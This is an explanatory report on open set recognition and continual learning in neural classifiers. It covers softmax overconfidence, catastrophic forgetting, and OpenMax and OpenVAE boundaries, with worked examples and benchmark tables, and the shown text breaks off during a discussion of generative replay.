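# Combining open set recognition with continual learning

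## Confident errors on new inputs and forgetting of old ones

Open set recognition means sorting inputs into known classes and rejecting those that belong to none of them. Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, each usually a group of new classes with their training data, when most or all of the data from earlier tasks is unavailable. Combining the two means building a classifier that can flag an input from a class it has never learned, and can later learn that class without losing the ones it already has. Neural networks are poor at both because they give confident answers to inputs unlike anything in their training data, and training on new classes tends to erase what they learned about old ones.

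### Why a classifier calls a truck a cat

Most classifiers rely on the closed-world assumption that every input they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training data, and so from one of the training classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. If the classifier cannot reject inputs, it labels every selfie as a dish. Such errors matter more in medicine and driving. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a lung-disease model that predates COVID-19 and a self-driving car that encounters a deer when its training classes include none.

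The last step of a typical neural classifier makes matters worse. The network computes a score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

People read p(k) as the model's confidence in class k. Because the total is fixed, lowering the confidence in one known class raises it in at least one other. With two classes, the higher confidence is at least 50%, whatever the input.

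A hypothetical classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might score a photograph of a truck 6 for cat and 1 for dog. Softmax then gives "cat" a confidence of e⁶ / (e⁶ + e¹) = 403.4 / 406.1, or about 99.3%. This depends only on the gap of 5 between the scores, so scores of −94 and −99 would give the same confidence. Softmax therefore discards the overall level of the scores, which might have indicated a poor match. Some later detectors use the raw scores for this reason.

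Real networks behave much like the invented one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got a confidence of 91%. They attributed this partly to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. But they also found that unknown inputs tend to receive lower confidence than correctly classified ones, even when both confidences are high. The highest softmax probability is therefore a crude but usable way to detect unfamiliar inputs, and it became the standard baseline.

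*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a geometric explanation for networks built from the most common kind of unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. When an input is multiplied by ever larger numbers, it moves away from the training data and eventually stays within one region, where each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless the leading scores change at exactly the same rate, the gap between them grows without limit and the network's confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

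Adding a third class, "neither", helps with the kinds of input the designers thought to collect. *A wholistic view of continual learning with deep neural networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2023) adopts an existing distinction between known unknowns, which a model treats with low confidence or which designers can supply as negative examples, and unknown unknowns, which nobody anticipated and which the model usually misclassifies with high confidence. A "neither" class full of trucks and chairs covers only known unknowns. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a specially constructed extra class stops confidence from becoming arbitrarily high far from the data. But this is little help if a photograph of a truck is close to the cats in the network's internal features, as it may be.

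### Open set recognition and its neighbours

In open set recognition, a classifier must assign known inputs to the right class and reject everything else. Novelty detection determines only whether an input is new. Yang and colleagues observe that its practitioners tend to treat novel inputs as material for later learning, whereas those in anomaly detection treat them as faults. Usage varies, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reserves "novelty detection" for the extreme case of a single known class.

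Out-of-distribution detection is harder to separate from open set recognition, because for ordinary classification the two have the same goal. They differ mainly in how researchers test them. In open set recognition, researchers usually split one dataset, for instance treating six of the ten handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. In out-of-distribution detection, they usually treat one whole dataset as known, such as CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), and a different one as unknown, such as SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Unknown digits resemble known digits more than house numbers resemble animals or vehicles, so splitting one dataset tends to make the test harder. Researchers in open set recognition also discourage training on extra outlier data, which many out-of-distribution methods depend on.

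Even these differences have faded. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, searched the leading conferences and journals up to June 2024 for papers built on vision-language models, which match images with text. They found none on open set recognition and concluded that it had merged into the harder cases of out-of-distribution detection. With these models, "unknown" now means an image that fits none of the class names a user supplies, even if the model saw thousands of similar images in its original training. Where the differences do not matter, this report calls all of this work "unknown detection".

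A detector gives each input a familiarity score, and two measures of its quality come up repeatedly. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores as more familiar than a random unknown one. Suppose three known inputs score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80, and two unknown inputs score 0.95 and 0.40. The detector ranks four of the six known-unknown pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a model can be very overconfident about every input and still reach a good AUROC, which is why the softmax baseline can work.

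A deployed system, though, needs a rejection threshold. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs accepted as known when the threshold keeps 95% of known inputs, so a lower value is better. If a threshold that accepts 95 of 100 cats and dogs also accepts 30 of 100 trucks, FPR95 is 30%.

### Why learning trucks erases cats

Suppose the owner of the cat-and-dog classifier adds a third output for trucks and trains the classifier on truck photographs alone. Training uses gradient descent, which computes a loss measuring the error on the current examples and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the first photograph scores 6 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for the untrained truck output, softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 99.1%, 0.7% and 0.2%. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the gradient on each score is its probability minus its target,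 which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The gradients are therefore +0.991 for cat, +0.007 for dog and −0.998 for truck, so the update pushes the cat score down hard and the truck score up.

If the batch also contained cats, they would push the parameters in the opposite direction, and training would settle on values that suit both. With trucks alone, the cat output keeps falling, the shared inner layers drift towards features that suit trucks, and the network can reach a very low loss by answering "truck" to every input. Confident errors make the forgetting worse here, because the more confidently the old classifier mistook trucks for cats, the more strongly the first corrections lower the cat output. Zhu and colleagues make a similar connection, tracing forgetting to new classes that land in regions of the feature space that known classes already occupy.

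Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed drastic forgetting after even a little training on new data. This was a surprise because Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had supposed in 1986 that the many small updates for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

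How much forgetting affects performance depends on what the model must do at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a network that learns pianos and guitars in one task, then saxophones and violins in the next. In task-incremental learning, the network is told which task each test image belongs to, so for an image from the second task it need only choose between saxophone and violin. In class-incremental learning, it gets the image alone and must choose among all four instruments, which includes telling a violin from a guitar even though it never saw the two together in training. Class-incremental learning can be divided into within-task prediction (choosing the right class among the classes of the correct task) and task prediction (working out which task the input belongs to). Task prediction is usually the main difficulty, and it resembles unknown detection.

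### Ways of protecting what a network has learned

Weight penalties keep the network's structure fixed and discourage changes to important parameters. After each task, the method estimates how important each parameter was, then adds to the new loss a term such as Σ_k Ω_k (θ_k − θ*_k)², where θ*_k is the old value of parameter k, θ_k the current value and Ω_k the estimated importance. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). These methods can work well when the task is given, but they often struggle in class-incremental learning because protecting the old weights does not train the network to tell guitars from violins.

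Distillation protects the network's outputs instead. A frozen copy of the old network labels some inputs, and the new network is trained to reproduce those labels while it learns the new task. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses the new task's own images for this, so it stores no old images. But in the truck example, the old network labels the truck 99.3% cat, and LwF trains the new network to reproduce that error.

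Stored replay keeps a small buffer of real examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training, so the cat examples again influence the model's updates directly. It uses extra memory and repeats computation, and it cannot be used where privacy rules forbid keeping old data. Generative replay trains a model to produce artificial examples of the earlier classes, so no originals need to be stored. A good generator is hard to train, especially when it too must learn in sequence, and a blurred cat-dog hybrid with a confident label can harm the next round of training.

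The remaining family of methods gives each task separate parameters, which can be an output layer, a mask over a shared network, or an entire network. Full separation eliminates forgetting, but the system must then choose which parameters to use for each image, and in class-incremental learning it isn't told which task the image belongs to.

Average accuracy and average forgetting summarise how well a network learns a sequence of tasks. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Average accuracy after T tasks is (1/T) Σ_j a(T, j), the mean over all tasks so far. Average forgetting is the mean, over earlier tasks, of the best accuracy the network ever had on the task minus its final accuracy. Both measures are necessary because forgetting an old task and failing to learn a new one can lower average accuracy equally. A network that forgets the old task completely and scores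 100% on the new one averages 50%, and so does a rigid network that still scores 100% on the old task but 0% on the new one.

For current figures, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, ran fifteen continual learning methods under identical conditions. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks of ten classes each and tested without task labels. These are some of their results:

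| Method | Protection | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint training | all earlier data kept | 70.5% | 4.5 points |
| BiC | stored replay, plus a correction for bias towards recent classes | 45.2% | 17.8 points |
| DynamicER | added parameters for each task, plus stored replay | 40.4% | 31.6 points |
| Plain replay | 2,000 stored images | 33.7% | 37.1 points |
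| LwF | distillation | 25.6% | 37.9 points |
| EWC | weight penalty | 9.1% | 78.4 points |

EWC's penalty seems to have preserved almost nothing from earlier tasks, since a network that got about nine in ten images of the last task right and every earlier image wrong would score about the same, averaging 9%. EWC's scores of 17.3% with five tasks and 4.6% with twenty fit this reading. BiC, the best of the fifteen methods in this setting, still scored about 25 points below joint training.

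### Two literatures and a closed test

Early papers demonstrated forgetting in 1989 and 1990, and a 1990 paper by Matan and colleagues described confident errors on unknown inputs. Research on the two problems then split. Open set recognition got its name only in 2013 and out-of-distribution detection around 2017, and work in both areas mostly tested how well a network trained once, on all its data, rejected unknown inputs. Continual learning research divided a familiar benchmark into tasks and measured how much accuracy the network kept on the classes taught so far. Bendale and Boult's open world recognition was one early exception. It set unknown inputs aside and added them as classes later, but it assumed that all the old data stayed available, so it did not have to deal with forgetting.

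Mundt and colleagues criticize this division in their 2023 survey. They object mainly that continual learning methods are compared on data guaranteed to come from the training distribution. After the third of ten tasks, the usual benchmark tests a model only on the classes from tasks one to three. It excludes images from tasks four to ten until the model has trained on them, although a deployed system could encounter similar images at any time. Many studies also supplied the task label at test time. A method could rank first on such a benchmark and still assign a known class to every unfamiliar object with complete confidence.

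The survey acknowledges that researchers kept using closed benchmarks so that results would be comparable. Its evidence that leaving out unknown inputs matters comes partly from networks trained without a sequence of tasks. In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of clothing had to classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers estimated its uncertainty by running it 50 times with random units switched off and comparing the answers. Even so, its confidence on the unknown images overlapped heavily with its confidence on clothing. This shows the danger for neural networks in general, but not how much worse or better sequential training makes it, and for years hardly anyone checked. As late as December 2025, Gupta and colleagues wrote that surveys and benchmarks had mostly examined open set recognition and continual learning independently. Their benchmark counts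 the classes of later tasks as unknowns until the model learns them, as the survey had recommended.

A separate detector placed in front of a continually trained classifier must also learn continually. Most detectors use the classifier's own scores or features, which shift with every task. A detector tuned to cats and dogs has to start accepting trucks once trucks become a known class, and it has to keep accepting cats after the cat images are gone.

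Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Probabilistic Deep Continual Learning through Generative Replay and Open Set Recognition*, used a dog-and-cat classifier much like the one above to ask how a model can avoid an obvious mistake when a new class appears, and how it can learn that class without full retraining. The classifier needs some estimate of where the cat and dog data end so that it can reject a truck. It also needs some representation of what cats and dogs look like, so that it can still recognize them after learning trucks without the original images. A boundary around the known data might meet both needs, if the same mechanism can determine which inputs to reject and which examples to rehearse.

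## Fitting a boundary around known data and flagging what falls outside it

### How much empty space a classifier claims

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal account of such a boundary. It started from the linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that can separate dogs from birds and frogs with a plane, labelling everything on one side a dog. The paper pointed out that nothing limits how far this label reaches, so a raccoon that falls on the dog side is labelled a dog even if it is nowhere near any dog in the training data. The classifier places its plane to leave the widest gap between the known classes, which is sensible for the space between them but provides no basis for labelling the unlimited space behind them.

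Scheirer and colleagues called the region far from all training examples open space, and proposed measuring how much of it a classifier claims for a class. Let f(x) be 1 wherever the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. Let S be a large ball that contains the class's training examples as well as the open space O. Open space risk is then

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Open space risk is the share of the volume labelled as a class that lies far from any example of that class. Suppose there is a single feature, all training cats have values between 0 and 10, and S extends to 100. A classifier that answers "cat" for every value above 0 labels 100 units of the line as cat, and 90 of those are open space, so its risk is 0.9. If it stops answering "cat" at 12, the risk falls to 2/12, or about 0.17.

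The formula uses volume because there is no reason to prefer one label to another far from the data, so all labels should count as equally likely there. But no probability distribution can be constant over an infinite space, so Scheirer and colleagues used a ratio of volumes inside a finite ball. They presented the formula as one of several possible definitions.

A classifier could avoid nearly all open space risk by rejecting almost everything, so open set recognition minimises a sum, R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_O is the open space risk, R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets how heavily that error counts. The 1-vs-set machine, introduced with this formula, adds a second plane on the far side of the known class, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half of all space. The slab would exclude the raccoon if the raccoon lay beyond the second plane, but the slab still extends infinitely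 in every direction parallel to the planes.

The region is closed on all sides only if the score falls with distance from the known data. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, introduced the compact abating probability, a model in which the probability of belonging to a class declines as a point moves from the known data towards open space. A threshold on this probability accepts only points in a limited region around the data. They estimated the decline with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that later methods also used.

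### OpenMax

Extreme value theory describes the largest or smallest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns the largest value in a big sample of independent measurements. If the distribution of that value, suitably rescaled, converges as the sample grows, the limit must belong to one of three families, one of which is the Weibull. A boundary around the cat class depends on how far the most unusual genuine cats lie from the average cat, and the theory offers a curve for those extreme distances without requiring a model of the whole class. The justification is looser for neural networks, where Mundt and colleagues describe the Weibull's suitability for distances between network features as an empirical finding.

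Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, brought the method to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for softmax. OpenMax leaves the trained network unchanged and uses the vector of class scores that would normally go into softmax. The pattern across the whole vector carries information. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the hammerhead score and also the scores for great white sharks and whales, while the scores for birds and baseballs stay low. An artificial "fooling" image, optimised until the network classifies it as a hammerhead with high confidence, usually raises the hammerhead score without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

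Fitting OpenMax takes one pass over the training data. For each class, the method averages the score vectors of the correctly classified training images, measures each vector's distance from the average, and fits a Weibull curve to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest per class. The curve gives the probability F(d) that an image at distance d from the average is an outlier for the class.

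At test time, OpenMax reduces the highest class scores according to these probabilities. For the class ranked i among the α highest, the revised score is

v̂_i = v_i × (1 − ((α − i)/α) × F_i(d_i))

so the top-ranked class can lose the most. Whatever the known classes lose goes to a new "unknown" class, which keeps the total constant, and a softmax over all the revised scores follows. The system rejects the image if "unknown" comes out on top or if the winning probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm in the paper has a bare exponential in place of F. Taken literally, that would penalise the images closest to the average, but the accompanying text describes F.)

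The truck from the previous section scored 6 for cat and 1 for dog, and softmax gave "cat" 99.3%. For simplicity, this example leaves out the rank weighting and revises only the top score. If the truck's score vector is far enough from the average cat's that F is 0.95, the cat score falls to 0.3 and the unknown class receives 5.7. Softmax then gives "unknown" 98.7%. Softmax alone would give a real cat with the same original scores the same 99.3% as the truck. If the real cat's F is 0.2, its revised scores are 4.8 for cat, 1 for dog and 1.2 for unknown, and "cat" still gets 95%.

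Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set contained 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 from 360 categories the network had not learned, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the plain network (12.3% of the 80,000), but only 3,450 more (4.3%) than softmax with the best possible confidence threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances per class made OpenMax reject more unknown images, but also more known ones.

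Bendale and Boult also proved that thresholding the unknown probability limits open space risk in the space of score vectors. The proof offers no protection when the network maps an unknown image close to a known class, and they say OpenMax will probably miss unknown classes that are only slight variants of known ones, such as another species of shark. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) lists several later methods that also fit Weibull curves to distances or scores, including one for recognising unfamiliar faults in machinery. OpenMax did poorly in later tests on sequentially trained networks.

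### A classifier that also has to reconstruct its input

OpenMax depends on the features the classifier has learned. A network trained only to separate cats from dogs can succeed with a few features that differ between the two, and may discard everything else, including features that would detect a truck's wheels. Mundt and colleagues raised a similar objection in their 2022 paper and proposed OpenVAE, which keeps the Weibull boundary but fits it inside a model that must also reconstruct its input.

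The model is a variational autoencoder with a classifier attached. It has three parts, and all tasks share them:

- The encoder turns an image x into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian distribution in the latent space, a space of far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels (60 in the main experiments). A random draw from this distribution gives the image's code, z.
- The decoder tries to reconstruct the image from z.
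- The linear classifier predicts the label y from z. It gains an output whenever a new class arrives.

The encoder never receives the label, so it works the same way on test images as in training. The classifier is linear so that training pushes each class into its own region of latent space, since a linear classifier can succeed only if flat planes separate the classes. The boundary fitted later needs this separation.

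Training maximises the following quantity, summed over all examples:

E[log p(x|z) + log p(y|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards correct classification, both averaged over random draws of z. The last term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how much q(z|x), the Gaussian that the encoder produced for this image, differs from the prior p(z), a standard Gaussian centred on the origin. When β is 1, the expression is a lower bound on log p(x, y), the log-probability of the image and its label together.

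With a single latent dimension, an encoding with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a divergence of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) from the prior. An encoding that exactly matches the prior has zero divergence but carries no information about the image. One with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a divergence of about 2.3. Training favors this second encoding when it reduces the combined reconstruction and classification loss by more than β times 2.3.

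A large β therefore squeezes all encodings together, while a small one lets them spread out. Mundt and colleagues showed this on handwritten digits with a two-dimensional latent space. At β = 1 the classes overlapped and test accuracy was 78.3%. Accuracy rose to 98.7% at β = 0.1 and 98.8% at 0.05. They warn that very small values turn the latent space into something like a lookup table, which makes it hard to sample from and casts doubt on the Weibull fit.

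They used a β of 0.1 throughout. This is less lenient than it looks, because they first divided the reconstruction loss by the number of pixels and the divergence by the number of latent dimensions. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels and 60 latent dimensions, it is equivalent to a β of about 1.3 without these divisions.

### Where the codes actually lie

The prior is a single hump centred on the origin. The codes of real data form a different shape, which Mundt and colleagues call the aggregate posterior, as others had done before them:

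q(z) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n q(z|x_n)

This is the average of the encoder's Gaussians over the N training examples. The divergence term pulls every Gaussian towards the origin, but the classifier needs gaps between the classes and the decoder needs different images to have different codes, so training reaches a compromise. When Mundt and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional latent space during sequential training on digits, the codes formed separate clusters, and the model added clusters as new digits arrived.

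An invented example with one latent dimension shows how badly the prior can mislead. Suppose the cats' codes cluster around −2 and the dogs' around +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two classes are equally common. The prior density is highest at 0, where it is 0.399, but the aggregate posterior density there is only 0.0003 because hardly any cat or dog has a code near 0. At +2, in the middle of the dogs' cluster, the prior density is only 0.054, while the aggregate posterior density is 0.399.

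The model could use the prior both to generate practice images for replay and to judge whether a new image is familiar. For replay, it would draw z from the prior. Values near 0 come up most often, and the decoder would turn them into something between a cat and a dog. To judge familiarity, the model would encode the new image and look up the prior density of its code. An image encoded at 0 would get the highest possible rating, although the model has seen almost nothing like it. Both errors occur because the prior assigns high density to a region that contains few codes. A rule that marks where the codes are dense would correct both, since the model could reject inputs whose codes fall in sparse regions and generate only from codes in dense ones. This is the density argument for treating unknown detection and forgetting as one problem. The next section covers the second use, filtered replay.

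Other researchers had found signs of the same mismatch. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) argues that using a single-peaked prior for data with many clusters is an important reason why generative models assign high likelihood to unknown inputs. Under suitable conditions, models trained on clothing images with a several-peaked prior assigned lower likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing.

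Mundt and colleagues considered remedying this by making the aggregate posterior itself the prior, but decided against it because such methods can be hard to apply in many dimensions, can overfit, or can need extra settings to tune. A boundary is a more modest substitute because it only has to separate the regions where codes are common from those where they are rare, without giving the density at every point.

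The argument is stronger for generation than for detection. If z lies among the codes of real dogs, the decoder was trained on codes like it and will probably draw a dog. Detection depends on the encoder, and nothing in the training objective stops the encoder from placing a truck's code among those of cats. A code in a sparse region is good evidence that an image is unusual, but a code in a dense region is much weaker evidence that it is familiar. How often unknown images land in dense regions has to be measured.

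### Drawing the boundary

The boundary requires no further training of the network. At the end of a task, OpenVAE runs the training examples through the encoder, keeps those that the classifier labels correctly, and averages their codes class by class. Each example's code is the mean of the encoder's Gaussian instead of a random draw. OpenVAE then measures how far each code is from its class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances, using a number equal to 5% of the class's examples. Leaving out misclassified examples keeps the boundary for dogs, for instance, from stretching to include a dog whose code lies among the cats.

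A Weibull distribution has three parameters, which NIST's *Weibull Distribution*, an entry in the American standards institute's statistics handbook, calls location, scale and shape. With τ for the location, λ for the scale and κ for the shape, the probability that a code at distance d from the mean of class c is an outlier for that class is

F_c(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ_c)/λ_c)^κ_c) for d ≥ τ_c, and 0 for smaller distances

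The location is the distance at which suspicion begins, the scale sets how quickly it grows, and the shape determines how abrupt the rise is. An image counts as unknown only if it is an outlier for every class, so the model takes the smallest of these probabilities,

ω(z) = min_c F_c(d_c)

and rejects the image if ω(z) exceeds a chosen threshold.

For example, a cat class might have location 0.05, scale 0.10 and shape 2. A new cat photograph whose code lies 0.08 from the class mean gives ((0.08 − 0.05)/0.10)² = 0.09, so its outlier probability is 1 − e^(−0.09), or about 0.09. A truck at distance 0.30 gives 2.5² = 6.25 and a probability of about 0.998. If the truck's outlier probability is even higher for the dog class, the minimum across the two classes is still 0.998, and the model rejects the truck at any threshold below that. A dog photograph would have an equally high outlier probability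 for the cat class, but the model treats it as known because its probability for the dog class is low. A rejection threshold of 0.95 puts the boundary around the cat class at a distance of about 0.22, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces that distance to about 0.13.

Mundt and colleagues write the formula differently in the paper's preprint, where they call the model OCDVAE. They put κ outside the exponential, as exp(−(d − τ)/λ)^κ, which multiplies the exponent by κ instead of raising the fraction to that power. In the worked case, the truck's value would fall only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the cat's would rise from 0.09 to 0.45. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the standard form.

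Both versions of the paper also take the absolute value of d − τ, which slightly raises the outlier score of codes very close to the class mean. In the worked case, a cat exactly at the mean would get 0.22 instead of 0. The absolute value might be useful for an oddly shaped class, such as a ring around an empty centre. The standard formula would accept a code in the hole, but taking the absolute value would make it an outlier if the ring were far enough from the centre.

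Mundt and colleagues discuss such rings when describing the method's limits. A single mean and a single curve per class can describe a compact cluster or a symmetrical ring, but not a class that splits into several clusters, as "dog" might if the encoder separated puppies from adult dogs. They had not encountered this problem in their experiments. They also note that the model must first train on clean data, because a boundary can't be drawn until the latent space has some structure.

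The choice of distance matters more than the paper suggests. OpenVAE uses cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors from the origin. A code at (10, 10) is at distance zero from a class mean at (1, 1), even though the two points are far apart. The accepted region is therefore an unbounded cone. Bendale and Boult warned in the supplement to their paper that cosine distance alone does not give a compact abating probability, so their guarantee about open space risk does not apply. In their tests, however, it did only marginally worse than a combination of cosine and Euclidean distance.

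Direction alone may be enough for the codes that OpenVAE draws from its prior. In 60 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian have a length close to √60 (about 7.7), so they differ mainly in direction. The codes of unknown images need not have a length near this value.

### Testing the boundary on unfamiliar datasets

To test detection, Mundt and colleagues trained the model on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, and then ran it on six datasets it had not been trained on. Three resemble FashionMNIST in format: handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST), and recordings of spoken digits converted into frequency images (AudioMNIST). The other three, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, contain photographs.

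They compared the boundary with two other ways of scoring an image. One was the entropy of the classifier's prediction, −Σ p(k) log p(k), which is high when the classifier spreads probability over many classes. The other was the reconstruction loss, which should be high for images of anything other than clothing because the model was trained on clothing. For each score, they set the threshold so that 95% of a held-out portion of the clothing images counted as known. The table gives the percentage of each dataset that each method flagged as unknown. It also includes OpenMax, which they applied to a separate classifier trained without a decoder.

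| Test images | Entropy | Reconstruction | OpenMax, separate classifier | OpenVAE boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 66.9% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| AudioMNIST | 61.9% | 63.0% | 93.0% | 94.8% |
| KMNIST | 56.1% | 28.7% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 99.7% | 71.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.6% | 98.9% | 72.1% | 95.9% |
| SVHN | 37.9% | 98.6% | 73.9% | 96.8% |
| FashionMNIST (known) | 5.1% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 5.2% |

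Because each threshold keeps about 95% of the known images, subtracting a figure from 100 gives roughly the FPR95. The boundary accepted 3% to 5% of the unknown images, while entropy accepted 33% to 62%. Entropy did worst on house numbers, which look nothing like clothes. The classifier evidently labelled most of them "shirt" or "bag" with its usual confidence.

The reconstruction method flagged nearly every photograph but only 0.6% of the handwritten digits, a lower rate than the 5.5% of clothing images it flagged by mistake. A digit is a few strokes on a black background, so it is probably easier to reconstruct pixel by pixel than a patterned shirt, even for a model that was not trained on digits.

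Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, had found a similar result in several kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, which gave some unknown datasets a higher likelihood than the ones they were trained on. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value, so a lower figure means a more probable image. A model trained on FashionMNIST needed 2.96 bits for unseen clothing images and only 1.83 for handwritten digits. One trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.46 bits for its own test images and 2.39 for house numbers. For one family of models, they could partly explain the gap by the means and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets. These statistics have little to do with whether an image belongs to a known class, which helps to explain why the same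 score can catch nearly all photographs and hardly any digits.

The boundary also separated clothing from most of the other data across a wide range of thresholds, while results for entropy and reconstruction depended heavily on the exact threshold. The boundary's lower sensitivity is useful in practice because no unknown images are available for tuning the threshold.

### What the decoder adds

OpenMax matched the OpenVAE boundary on handwritten digits and came close on the other greyscale sets, but fell more than 20 points behind on photographs. The two classifiers were about equally accurate on clothing, at 90.5% and 90.9%, so a difference in accuracy does not explain the gap. The preprint reports the same numbers for the separate classifier as "latent EVT" (extreme value theory), the name it also uses for the boundary in the joint model. This suggests that both columns come from one method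 fitted to two differently trained networks, which would make the comparison cleaner than the name "OpenMax" implies.

Mundt and colleagues attribute this to the joint model having to account for the images as well as their labels, so that it keeps features a pure classifier would drop. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but they did not isolate the cause. The detection table also gives only one figure for each combination and does not show how much it varies between training runs.

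They also considered whether entropy did poorly because an ordinary network has fixed weights and cannot represent uncertainty about them. To allow for this, they retrained all the models with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages the outputs of repeated runs with random units switched off. With 50 passes per image, the joint model's entropy score flagged between 59% and 85% of the unknown datasets, compared with 38% to 67% before. It still trailed the boundary, which stayed between 94.6% and 96.8% and did not benefit from the 50-fold increase in computation. The separate classifier with OpenMax got worse on every dataset and flagged only 45% to 77%.

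How much the boundary helps depends on the training data. For a joint model trained on handwritten digits instead of clothing, entropy alone flagged at least 95% of every unknown dataset, and the boundary raised this to more than 99%. For one trained on spoken digits, entropy flagged between 86% and 99%, and the boundary again flagged more than 99%. Reconstruction again missed nearly all of the handwritten digits, flagging only 0.6%. The boundary's benefit was thus clearest for the model trained on clothing, which was also the least accurate of the three on its own classes.

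### How far the results reach

All the unknown images came from entirely different datasets, so a model trained on clothing, for example, had to reject pictures of house numbers. Mundt and colleagues did not test the harder case of training on nine types of clothing and then presenting a tenth. A cat-and-dog classifier in use will be given images of foxes as well as trucks, and a fox may well get a code inside the boundary around the dogs, as Bendale and Boult's experience with closely related classes suggests. The figures near 96% therefore show that the boundary can detect a large change in the kind of input, but not how well it detects unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

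More seriously for a method meant for continual learning, the model in these tests had learned a single dataset with all its classes available at once. Mundt and colleagues tested detection and forgetting separately, partly so that readers could compare each with existing work. They left for future work a combined experiment in which unknown data is present throughout a sequence of tasks. The detection results therefore apply only to a boundary fitted to the codes of real images, in a latent space that no later task had changed.

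In sequential training, every new task updates the encoder and moves the codes of the old classes, so OpenVAE must recompute their means and Weibull curves. By then the real images of those classes are gone, and it has to use images generated by the decoder. For example, after the model has learned trucks, it fits the boundary around cats to generated cats, and the boundary can be no more accurate than those images.

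## Using the same boundary to choose what is rehearsed

### How replay errors accumulate

OpenVAE also relies on its generated cats to keep recognising cats. This is generative replay, and Mundt and colleagues build it from the model's own decoder and classifier. Before each new task, the current model produces examples of all the old classes in three steps:

1. It draws a code z from the prior.
2. The decoder turns z into an image.
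3. The classifier predicts a class from z, which becomes the image's label.

The model then trains on these examples together with the real images of the new task. With N_t real examples and N′_t generated ones, the loss is

L_t = ½ · (1/N_t) Σ L(real) + ½ · (1/N′_t) Σ L(generated)

The new task therefore has as much weight as all the old ones combined. In the last of five equal tasks, the new classes have half the total weight and each of the four earlier tasks has an eighth.

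In the earlier one-dimensional example, with cats' codes around −2 and dogs' around +2, about 68% of draws from the prior fall between −1 and 1, where only about 2% of the real codes lie. The classifier still labels each of the resulting cat-dog hybrids, so a code at 0.1 is labeled "dog" and a code at −0.1 is labeled "cat". The model then trains on these hybrids as if they were good examples of their classes.

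In the next round, the decoder copies its own copies, so by the fifth task the model is rehearsing the first task's classes from fourth-generation copies. If a tenth of the still-recognisable images became unrecognisable in each round, about 66% would be recognisable after four rounds.

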